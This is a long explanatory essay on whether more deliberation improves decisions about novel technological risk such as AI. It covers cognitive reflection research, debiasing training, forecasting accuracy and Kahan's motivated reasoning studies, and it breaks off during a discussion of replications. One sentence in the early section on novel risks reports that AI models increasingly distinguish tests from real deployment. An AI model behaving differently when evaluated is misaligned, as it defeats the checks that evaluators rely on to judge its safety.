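# Does more deliberation among decision-makers improve collective responses to novel technological risk?

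## What deliberation means and how a better response would be recognised

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons and evidence before a decision, whether alone or in a group. Governments, companies and scientific bodies deliberate about new technologies that might do serious harm, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most prominent example. They have to decide whether to permit the technology, restrict it, attach conditions or wait, without the kind of accident statistics that regulators of cars or boilers have. A novel technological risk here means a possible harm from a technology too new for its track record to show how often that harm occurs.

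Researchers disagree about whether more deliberation would improve decisions about novel technological risk, partly over the facts and partly because the terms are ambiguous. "More deliberation" can mean a minister thinking for another evening, a committee holding another meeting, or a panel adding a round of anonymous questionnaires. "Improve" is also ambiguous, since a decision can be better informed but come too late.

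### Three activities under one name

The glossary of *Understanding Risk* (US National Research Council, National Academies Press, 1996) defines deliberation broadly, as any process for communicating about issues and considering them collectively, including bargaining, mediation, debating, consulting and commenting. *Deliberation may improve decision-making*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses a much narrower definition, in which people exchange reasons as equals and aim at a shared practical judgement. This excludes negotiation, adversarial debate and open-ended talk. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* (Oortwijn, Husereau and colleagues, 2022) also centres its definition on reasoning, and distinguishes deliberation from the procedures and events that support it.

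The choice of definition can settle a dispute before anyone collects data. A ministry that invites written comments on a draft rule has deliberated more under the Research Council's definition but not under Rethink Priorities'. Neither definition covers a person who thinks alone. It is more useful to divide the subject by what people do.

**Reflection** is deliberation by one person, who checks a first answer before accepting it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studies experts at work, describe a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. About half the students at the most selective American universities got this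 wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

Anyone can settle the answer to that puzzle by adding two prices, but other errors are harder to catch. If an interviewer first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people give a much higher estimate of the average than if the interviewer had mentioned $30,000. Kahneman and Klein put the expected gap at $35,000. People make the estimate with deliberate effort, but by then expensive cars have come to mind rather than Volkswagens. They could think about that biased sample for a long time without noticing the bias.

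**Free discussion** is group talk with no rules about who speaks, in what order, or how the group combines its members' views. **Structured deliberation** follows a set procedure, usually with private estimates first and a fixed way of combining them. One example is the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts works towards consensus through a series of questionnaires. Deliberative polls are less tightly structured. Their organisers recruit a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question competing experts and talk in small groups, and survey them before and after. Rules can change how discussion affects a group's views. Rethink Priorities cites an experiment in Finland in which citizens discussed the future of the Swedish language there. Groups that talked freely moved further towards the side they already leaned to, while a facilitator and explicit norms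 reversed that tendency.

Real events mix these activities, so a study which finds that "deliberation" changed people's attitudes may have found an effect of reading, of talking, or of both. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase, which included much private reflection, than in the formal discussion. Landemore and Mercier note in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* that critics of deliberative democracy use this finding to argue that solitary reflection changes more minds than talk does. But the finding comes from one jury on one issue, and Rethink Priorities cites a randomised field experiment on deliberative polling in which the deliberations themselves produced most of the change.

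### What makes a risk novel

In familiar work, experience often takes the place of long deliberation. The fire commanders Klein studied in the 1980s usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect a life-threatening infection in an infant before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein attribute such skill to an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Where either is missing, long experience may produce confidence but little skill. In Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

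Decision-makers facing a novel technology have no past cases to learn from, unlike the nurse, who has seen many sick infants. Even experts can lack relevant experience. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding, a fire unlike any they had learned from.

Feedback is slow, missing or misleading. Officials see nothing happen whether they have prevented a disaster or banned something harmless. Feedback can also confirm a mistake. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. His hunches came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. With AI, tests before release are meant to supply early feedback, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,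 Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary deployment.

Some mistakes are also permanent. When a company publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can copy and run the model, and the company can't recall it. Trial and error is a reasonable way to regulate most products, but it works badly when the first serious error may be irreversible.

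Finally, the technology changes while people study it. Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Waiting also makes a technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes Collingridge's dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little to manage a risk well, but by the time they know enough, groups with an interest in the technology obstruct control. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI.

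Decision-makers therefore have to rely more on deliberation when a risk is novel, because they can't rely on experience, and it is also harder to tell whether they have deliberated well. Their confidence is a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is, so thin and repetitive evidence can leave people very sure of themselves.

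### Four ways a response can be better

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. A forecaster has good calibration if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.8 occur. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast as the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

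Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark.

A single score says little, because a sensible forecast can be unlucky, so researchers average over many questions. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score works out as

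*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster says. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A person who gives a fair coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads will average 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, worse than the benchmark.

The Brier score is less helpful for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%. If the disaster does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference would hardly show in an average over ordinary questions, yet the two advisers disagree tenfold about the expected harm. Evidence that some way of deliberating improves Brier scores on everyday political and economic questions therefore does not by itself show that it improves estimates of very small probabilities.

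A good decision depends not only on good probabilities but also on the options people thought of, what each would cost and how much they care about each harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and is certain to prevent a possible loss of $100 million. On expected cost, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 1%. If deliberation moves an official's estimate from 2% to a more accurate 5%, her forecast improves but her decision stays the same. If the chance was in fact 2%, then in 49 cases out of 50 the loss would not have happened even without the safeguard, and buying it will look like a waste. Outcomes are therefore an unreliable test of a single decision, and decisions about novel risks tend to be one-offs.

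Perhaps for this reason, researchers have measured decision quality much less than one might hope. The National Research Council conceded in *Understanding Risk* that the parts of its recommended process had no clear definitions of success. Rethink Priorities found that the literature dealt more with whether deliberation occurs than with how it affects outcomes. One exception, a comparison of four national legislatures, found that higher-quality debate tended to accompany more unanimous decisions, but found no evidence that it led to decisions more favourable to the worst-off.

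A better response must also be timely, because delay can cancel out a gain in accuracy. Some AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Suppose a legislature's advisers spend two years working out the amount at which models become dangerous, and their answer is right for every model they examined. Meanwhile, developers learn to get more out of a model by giving it extra computing power when it answers, a technique known as inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine such thresholds. The advisers' judgement would have improved over the two years, but by the time the threshold became law, dangerous models could fall below it.

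The harm done by a late response is seldom quantified, but it has been for the British response to Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* judged that response a repeated case of "too little, too late". The best-known figure comes from modelling reported by the newspaper Dawn, which estimated that a lockdown one week before 23 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry also thought that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary. However, a virus is not a technology, and slowness was only part of the failure. Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, quotes the Inquiry's conclusion that governments had failed to appreciate the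 scale of the threat. Ministers can act late because they misjudge a danger or because they take too long to judge it correctly, and we cannot tell which from the death toll.

Acceptance by those affected is a separate criterion. People may reject an accurate and prompt decision because they had no part in it, or welcome a bad one because the process seemed fair. The National Research Council counted anyone who may experience benefit or harm as affected, whether or not they know about it. Deliberation does not reliably gain these people's acceptance. British polling cited by Rethink Priorities suggested that the public would trust citizens' juries more than elected representatives, but other studies found participants more anxious and frustrated after deliberating than before.

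With long-lasting risks, many of the people affected are not yet born, so someone has to speak for them. In a Japanese laboratory game, groups of three chose between taking a larger payment now and leaving the pot intact for later groups. When one member negotiated on behalf of later groups, 60% of groups preserved the pot, compared with 28% without a negotiator. The discussions lasted only ten minutes, which suggests that who is represented can matter a great deal even when deliberation is brief.

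### Who the decision-makers are

Elected politicians pass laws, and officials draft and enforce the detailed rules. Expert panels advise both, usually without power to decide. Company boards and executives often act before any of these groups. AI developers, for example, decide when to release a model, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate their decisions about acceptable risk beforehand.

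Most experiments on deliberation use students or ordinary citizens. Far fewer use serving politicians, who may behave differently because they have seats to defend. Rethink Priorities observes that politicians tend to negotiate rather than deliberate, and that electoral cycles push them to focus on the short term. One study it cites scored 4,488 speeches from the German, Swiss and US parliaments and found more respectful behaviour under Swiss grand coalitions than under the German or US rules. More generally, debate is better when party discipline is low, the issue is not polarised and the discussion is private. The same legislator may reason quite differently in a private committee than in a televised session under a party whip.

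Citizens may not always deliberate better than politicians. In Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll of voters from across the European Union, only 28% of participants both gave a sophisticated justification for a view and listened respectfully. Accountability and high stakes encourage people to weigh arguments, and politicians face both. Deliberation also changes people's minds more when they have no settled views on an issue. A very new technology may be such an issue for politicians too, at least until the parties have taken sides.

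Experts need separate treatment because their skill is often uneven. Kahneman and Klein cite auditors who are good with hard data such as accounts receivable but may be much worse with signs of fraud. A specialist who understands how an AI system works may lack comparable skill in predicting what criminals or markets will do with it. Company boards weigh a risk that falls largely on outsiders against revenue for the company, a conflict that most laboratory participants never face.

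### Four views of more deliberation

Some people hold that decision-makers should think harder before acting, because first impressions of an unfamiliar danger are often wrong and reflection catches the errors. They disagree with others about whether reflecting more brings people closer to the truth or only makes them more confident.

Others argue that deliberation entrenches existing beliefs, because people use the extra thought and discussion to defend the conclusions they already wanted. The test is whether people who start with opposed views move towards the evidence or further apart when they deliberate about the same material.

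A third group accepts that deliberation may improve judgement but objects that it takes too long, so that the harm or loss of control during the delay outweighs the improvement. Their case depends on how fast the situation worsens and whether a temporary safeguard can keep it stable until deliberation ends.

The remaining view is that the procedure matters more than the amount of deliberation, so that an hour under good rules improves a group's answer more than a week of free discussion. Researchers could test this by changing the rules while holding the people, information and time constant, and seeing whether the group's answer improves.

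## The case that decision-makers should think harder before acting

People usually start by treating an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one. An official who has to decide about an AI system that writes software may think first of spreadsheets, computer viruses, or the last technology that newspapers got wrong. Each comparison suggests a policy before she has learned anything about the system itself. That policy is sometimes right, but somebody has to check whether the old case resembles the new one. The main reason for wanting decision-makers to reflect more is that people in a hurry tend to skip this check.

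Discussion can also help a group combine what its members know separately, if they speak up. An engineer may know how a safeguard fails, and a police officer may know who would want it to fail, but neither can judge the danger alone.

Discussion may also improve the reasoning itself. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for use in argument, so that people could persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. On this argumentative theory of reason, people examine their own arguments less carefully, because a speaker gains little by attacking her own case, and examine other people's more carefully, because a listener who accepts bad arguments gets misled. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016. Their participants solved reasoning problems, wrote down their reasons, and then assessed answers and reasons presented as other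 people's. One set was in fact their own. Of the participants who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer was wrong. A decision-maker who thinks alone therefore lacks a good critic, and might gain more from discussing the problem with someone else than from thinking about it for longer.

Researchers cited by Rethink Priorities found that diverse perspectives put people in a deliberative frame of mind, as does the prospect of having to explain a judgement. But Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999, concluded that it encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgement.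 People who know the audience's view tend to shift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for justifications. By these standards, an official who must explain her reasoning to a competent panel with no declared position is more likely to think self-critically than a minister defending a decision he has already announced.

Deliberation is also more valuable before an irreversible decision, such as publishing an AI model's weights. A small gain in accuracy matters far more there than in approving a toaster, which a regulator can recall, even if waiting reveals no new information.

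Most of this case depends on the claim that reflection catches errors. Psychologists have tested this claim in great detail on individuals, and much of that work uses a single arithmetic puzzle.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. It consists of three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and one of them is the bat-and-ball problem. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together cost 1.10:

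*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05

Most people instead subtract 1.00 from 1.10 and stop. They have answered an easier question, which is what the ball would cost if the bat cost a dollar. For any total *T* and difference *D*, the ball costs (*T* − *D*)/2, so anyone who stops after the subtraction gives twice the right price. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* cites a meta-analysis in which the success rate on this problem was about 32%.

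According to research reviewed in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), people with high scores are also less prone to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed scenario is more likely than one of its parts (for example, that a cyberattack that causes a blackout is more likely than a blackout). They also make better use of base rates, which matter when interpreting a warning of a rare harm. Suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has only an 8 in 107 chance (about 7%) of being ill, but people who ignore the base rate give a far higher estimate.

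However, one experiment in the same review found that low scorers were no more susceptible than high scorers to anchoring, the error that distorts people's estimates of German car prices. We should expect this if reflection helps people notice a faulty calculation but not a biased sample of memories.

Nearly all these tasks contain a trap. Decisions about a new technology may too, but they also require people to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence, and it was not obvious that reflective people would do that better. The 2026 study tested this on 249 people, mostly students. In each of 250 tasks, participants saw four experts' predictions about two stocks and how often each expert had been right before, and then chose a stock.

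Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, used the same kind of task, and one of their problems shows what a rational choice involves. An expert who is right 87% of the time rates both stocks well, which does nothing to separate them. Another, also right 87% of the time, favours stock A. The remaining two, right 76% and 60% of the time, favour stock B. A head count favours B. But if the experts err independently, the correct method is to multiply their odds of being right:

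For A: 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7

For B: (0.76/0.24) × (0.60/0.40) ≈ 4.8

Stock A is therefore the better bet, at odds of about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 58%.

Participants in the larger study made the rational choice 85% of the time on average, and those with higher reflection scores made it more often. The correlation was 0.32, so scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation between people.

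The correlation does not show that reflection made those people more rational. Reflection scores also correlated strongly (0.62) with intelligence test scores, and someone who is quick with numbers may solve the bat-and-ball problem and weigh up the experts without stopping to reflect. Once the researchers controlled for intelligence, age and sex, the link between reflection scores and rational choice fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They did not measure numeracy, which might account for some of the remaining link.

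High scorers also spent no more time on their choices than low scorers, which is odd if their advantage came from extra thought. They did not describe themselves as more prudent either, a trait that includes deliberating carefully. People who took longer did choose better (a correlation of 0.40), but that could be because conscientious people both take their time and pay attention.

### What happens when people have more or less time

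To find out whether reflection causes accuracy, researchers have to change how much people reflect. Forst and Glöckner randomly divided 128 people into two groups and gave them 60 of the stock problems. They told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to take their time and choose consciously. The deliberate group spent about 9.2 seconds on each problem and made the rational choice 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group.

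Errors fell from 13% to 9%, a meaningful gain. Whether a reduction of four percentage points is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be reversed. But the experiment had no group that worked at its own pace, so we cannot tell whether taking care reduced errors or rushing increased them.

Work on the bat-and-ball problem suggests that rushing people hurts their reasoning more than extra time helps it. *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024) notes that Andrew Meyer and Frederick ran 59 studies with 72,310 people, mainly on this puzzle. In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer says that time pressure greatly reduces the number of people who solve it, while encouraging them to take extra time has little effect. If officials respond the same way, protecting them from being rushed would do more good than urging them to think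 longer when they already have enough time.

One experiment helps explain why extra time does so little. Meyer and Frederick told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone thought so. They asked other people to work out the two prices, and most arrived at the same $100 and $10. Three-quarters of that group then maintained that the prices differed by $100. The subtraction was no harder for them, but they now had an answer to defend, and they judged the difference to fit it. *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* describes another study, in which the question stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to type the number 5 in the blank. Even then, 23% failed to do so, though some may not have been reading.

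Practice does not correct the error either. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 versions of the problem in a row, and most of their answers stayed wrong, both at first and after time to reconsider. Raoelison (2019) found that telling people whether they were right made no significant difference to their performance, although they slowed down after learning of a mistake. These results give little reason to hope that officials will correct themselves, since decisions about novel risks seldom come with feedback this fast or clear.

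Meyer and Frederick could stop people from giving the tempting answer only by changing the question so that the easy calculation no longer produced a plausible number. For policy, that suggests paying more attention to how advisers frame a problem. In Meyer's example, someone borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year. The easy calculation gives 20% interest, but because most of the money goes back early, the effective annual rate is 41.3%. Meyer predicts that many borrowers would stick to 20% even after hearing the explanation, but an adviser who reports the effective rate from the start spares them the mistake.

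### Good first answers and second thoughts

The argument for thinking harder depends on the assumption that people make mistakes at first and then correct them. Bago and De Neys (2017) describe this as the standard model, in which a fast process supplies an answer and slower thought may correct it. They tested it by asking participants to answer each problem twice.

The procedure makes reflection as difficult as possible when participants first answer a problem. In the version used in *Adieu Bias*, they memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid, then have three seconds to answer while remembering it. Memorising the dots uses up the mental capacity that deliberation needs. They then see the problem again, with no dots or deadline, and can change their answer.

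*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises research in which the vast majority of people who finished with the correct answer had given it the first time. If the standard model were right, most of them would have started with the wrong answer. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, challenged the model again in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Even so, most people were wrong both before and after thinking in three of Bago's studies, where the success rate on that problem was between 18% and 27%.

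*The smart intuitor* found a similar pattern for cognitive ability, which correlated more strongly with getting the first answer right (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22). People with higher ability correct wrong answers somewhat more often, but their main advantage is making fewer initial mistakes.

Meyer is sceptical about how intuitive these first answers were. Participants saw many versions of the same problem, and a lot of the fast correct answers came from later rounds, when people may have been applying a method they had already worked out. Response times in *Slower is not always better* give him some support, since people who solved the bat-and-ball problem took longer than those who gave the tempting answer. Raoelison's results fit either reading. Few people learned to solve the problem, but those who did then kept solving it at the first attempt.

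On either account, people who answer well quickly are drawing on something they learned earlier, whether in school or ten minutes ago. Good first answers should therefore be rarer when a technology's risks are new than they are in these experiments.

Another difficulty is that people have to notice that they need to reflect. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that critical assumptions of the popular fast-and-slow models are poorly conceived. He proposes that several intuitions arise at once and compete, and that people start to deliberate only when the conflict leaves them uncertain enough. An official whose intuitions about a new technology all agreed would feel no such conflict, even if they all came from the same misleading comparison, so someone else would have to prompt her to deliberate.

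*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) provides the best evidence that reconsidering an answer helps people with tasks other than arithmetic. The researchers recruited 1,012 Americans online to judge whether 16 headlines that had circulated on social media were true. Half were, and equal numbers favoured each political party. One group judged each headline within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then judged it again without either constraint. Another group judged each headline once, without constraints.

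After thinking, people believed fewer of the false headlines, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything. The improvement was the same whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics. Because each person judged the headlines both before and after thinking, differences in intelligence cannot explain the improvement, though they might explain a correlation with test scores.

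On headlines that went against their own party, people who answered only once, without time pressure, told true from false better than people who reconsidered a first answer given within seven seconds. A separate test of 623 people found the same for politically neutral headlines. The people who reconsidered seem to have stayed too close to their first answer, even though they had been forced to rush it. A minister who announces a provisional view and promises to reflect on it may have the same trouble, and she has more to lose by changing her mind.

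### Training, and open-mindedness

Teaching people what to think about may help more than telling them to think longer. In a 2015 study, Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single training session in which they either played a computer game or watched a video about common biases, such as anchoring and the habit of seeking evidence that confirms one's own view. The game reduced bias on their tests by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% at first, and that effect also lasted.

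These participants knew what the tests were about, which makes it easier to be on guard. In a study published in 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge looked at 290 graduate students who took similar training either before or after working on a business case, without being told that the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had worried about the effect of cold weather on its seals. Students who had already had the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Course timetables determined who trained first, not random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, this is about the closest that studies of such training have come to testing a decision on technological risk.

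The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, tested training in probability on thousands of volunteers. The training covered habits such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates. Over four years, people randomly assigned to it had Brier scores, which measure forecast error, 6% to 11% lower than those of people without it. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would have averaged between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest, but the training took less than an hour, and the questions were about real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

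All of these courses taught people to look for particular things, such as a base rate or evidence against the favoured hypothesis, rather than just making them deliberate for longer. That may be why the benefits lasted. Someone who takes an extra hour without knowing what to look for may spend it going over the same considerations.

Some people are willing, without training, to seek out evidence against their own views, weigh it fairly and change their minds. Psychologists call this disposition actively open-minded thinking and measure it by questionnaire. Christie Newton, Justin Feeney and Gordon Pennycook found that it predicted mistaken beliefs about Covid-19, and the ability to tell true from false news about vaccines, much better than the Cognitive Reflection Test did.

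That comparison is more relevant than most because Covid-19 was a new danger and much of the public had to form a view of it from scratch. It suggests that people misjudge such dangers more because they don't look for reasons to doubt what they already think than because they can't check a sum. But it is another correlation, and it relies on self-reports. People who like to think of themselves as open-minded may also trust scientists, and trusting scientists was enough to get the answers about vaccines right. For appointments to an expert panel, a record of changing one's mind for good reasons would be better evidence of open-mindedness than a questionnaire.

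### Risks that have no answer yet

Researchers can score answers to the bat-and-ball problem because they know what the ball costs, but nobody knows the correct probability that a new kind of AI system will help to cause a disaster. People can still detect some errors in reasoning about such risks. A panel that gives a 5% chance to a cyberattack that causes a blackout and a 3% chance to a blackout from any cause has made a mistake, whatever the true probabilities are. An official who takes an alarming test result at face value, without asking how often harmless systems produce the same result, has also made a mistake. Reflection, especially after training, should help with mistakes like these.

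It is less clear that reflection helps people decide how much they care about each outcome. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, researchers gave about 1,100 people moral dilemmas in which they could harm one person to save several. People under time pressure chose to do so in 48.6% of cases and people who had to wait did so in 45.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Although the dilemmas had no right answer, this result gives some reason to doubt that officials would reach different priorities if they took more time. The public may still prefer that officials deliberate, since people rated deliberation above intuition for complex problems in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks*. That would be a reason to expect greater acceptance of the decision, but not greater accuracy.

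The harder problem is missing or mistaken background knowledge. People could reject false headlines on reflection because they already knew enough to see that the stories were implausible. Reflection had a different effect when the same researchers studied a more technical subject. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) asked Americans how far they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and others had no constraints. With time to think, people who accepted climate change agreed less with the arguments against it, and people who denied it agreed with those arguments more, so each group's judgements moved closer to what it already believed. Bago and colleagues point out that this can be rational, since a surprising claim may well come from an unreliable source, but it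 took the deniers further from the scientific consensus.

In a further sample of 4,733 people, the less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation had increased the influence of prior beliefs on how people judged it (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments). With a novel technology, nearly every argument is unfamiliar. An official who already believes that AI is much like earlier software may therefore spend an extra week finding good reasons to dismiss a warning, while a colleague who is already alarmed may find equally good reasons to believe it.

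## The case that deliberation entrenches existing beliefs

Deliberation can also entrench beliefs through motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the person already wants. People may want a conclusion because they have money at stake or because the alternative frightens them. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, has studied another reason, loyalty to a group. His work is the main source of the claim that careful thought can make disagreements about risk worse.

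### Kahan's argument

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues conclude that it makes sense, from an individual's point of view, to believe what her group believes. A voter who is wrong about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate by herself. But if her friends and colleagues treat a particular view of it as a sign that someone is one of them, she may lose their trust by rejecting that view. If everyone believes what their group believes, the country will be slow to agree about dangers its people share.

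Kahan predicts that once a belief about risk has become a sign of loyalty to a group, the best reasoners on each side will be the furthest apart. Almost anyone can find out what their friends think, but skilled reasoners are better at spotting the flaw in an unwelcome study or finding support for their own side in a complicated one. Many people instead blame public disputes about risk on ignorance of science or on gut feelings, which would imply that opponents move closer together as they learn more and think harder.

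Kahan and his co-authors think that few questions of fact become badges of group membership. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. Kahan expects better reasoners to reach better conclusions on questions like these. So his argument applies to a new technology only if opinions about it have come to signal which side someone is on.

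It is unclear how the argument applies to people in power. A minister who misjudges a risk can harm millions, so she has a far better reason than any voter to be accurate. But she can also lose her job for contradicting her party.

### Nanotechnology, climate change and open-mindedness

One of Kahan's earlier experiments dealt with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Most people knew little about it. Polls had found that the few Americans familiar with it tended to think it safe, and some commentators inferred that everyone else would agree as they learned more.

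In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Kahan's team tested this on 1,850 people, some of whom read balanced information about the risks and benefits. Compared with people who read nothing, readers with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to favour free enterprise and established authority, were more inclined to think that the benefits outweighed the risks. Readers with egalitarian and communitarian values were more inclined to think the reverse. The team also found that people who liked technology in general were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, which would explain the polls even if learning about it had not made anyone more favourable.

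Of all Kahan's studies, the nanotechnology study most resembles the situation of an official who meets a new technology for the first time. But it is weak evidence of group loyalty, because hardly anyone could have known what their group thought of nanotechnology. The participants probably relied on their general attitudes to industry and technology. This is not obviously a mistake, since someone who believes that companies usually hide the dangers of their products has a reason to expect hidden dangers in the next one. The researchers also could not tell which side had moved closer to the truth, because nobody knew how risky nanotechnology was.

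In 2012 Kahan and colleagues surveyed people about climate change and nuclear power, where the sides were well established. People with opposed values disagreed most about these risks if they scored highly on science literacy and numeracy (skill in understanding and using numbers). The study was not an experiment, so something other than skill may have produced the pattern. For example, people who follow politics closely may know more science and also hear more from their own side.

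In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) ran an experiment on 1,750 American adults. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick problems that includes the bat-and-ball question, and then rated on a six-point scale how strongly they agreed that the test is good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is. Kahan told everyone that psychologists believed it was. He also told one group that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and another group that people who reject it score higher.

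Participants who heard nothing about climate change rated the test about 3.0, whatever their politics. When they heard that believers in climate change score higher, liberals rated it 3.5 on average and conservatives 2.4. When they heard that sceptics score higher, liberals rated it 2.6 and conservatives 3.1. Both groups were about equally prone to rating the test higher when the reported results favoured their side.

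Kahan's more important prediction was that people with high scores would divide more sharply, and the results were mixed. Among people who had heard that sceptics score higher, the gap between the shares of liberals and conservatives who called the test valid was 28 percentage points wider for high scorers than for low scorers. Among people who had heard the opposite claim, the gap was only 8 points wider for high scorers, which could easily have been chance. Kahan suggests that the instructions were hard to follow and that low scorers may have missed the less familiar claim that sceptics are more open-minded. If so, some low scorers looked less biased only because they had misunderstood what they read.

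### Skin cream and gun control

A judgement about whether a test is valid has no right answer, so Kahan and colleagues next used a problem that has one. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People were more likely to recover without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better (74.8%), compared with 107 of the 128 who did not (83.6%). Many people conclude that the cream works because they notice that far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), or that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), though far more people used it than went without.

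Other participants saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows were cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. In each version, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the cream or the ban appeared to work.

Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly in the skin-cream version, but only 57% did in the gun version. In the gun version, more numerate liberals were much better than less numerate liberals at reading tables in which the ban reduced crime, but hardly any better at reading tables in which crime went up. Conservatives showed the reverse pattern.

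Kahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that people check an answer only when they dislike it. If a first glance at the table gives a welcome result, even a skilled reader accepts it. If the result is unwelcome, she looks again and, because she is good with numbers, finds the mistake. Similarly, if officials ordered a second review only of reports they disliked, each review might be honest and competent, but they would catch errors only in those reports.

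These studies compare people who reason well with people who reason less well. None of them varied how long participants thought about the problem, so even if the results are right, they do not show that a given official would become more biased by deliberating longer.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave the same numbers to 746 people, mostly British. The political version was about whether a stricter immigration policy had reduced radicalisation. Participants misread unwelcome results more often, but the bias was neither stronger nor weaker among the more numerate. The researchers had money to recruit fewer than half of the 1,600 people they had planned, so they could have missed a small effect.

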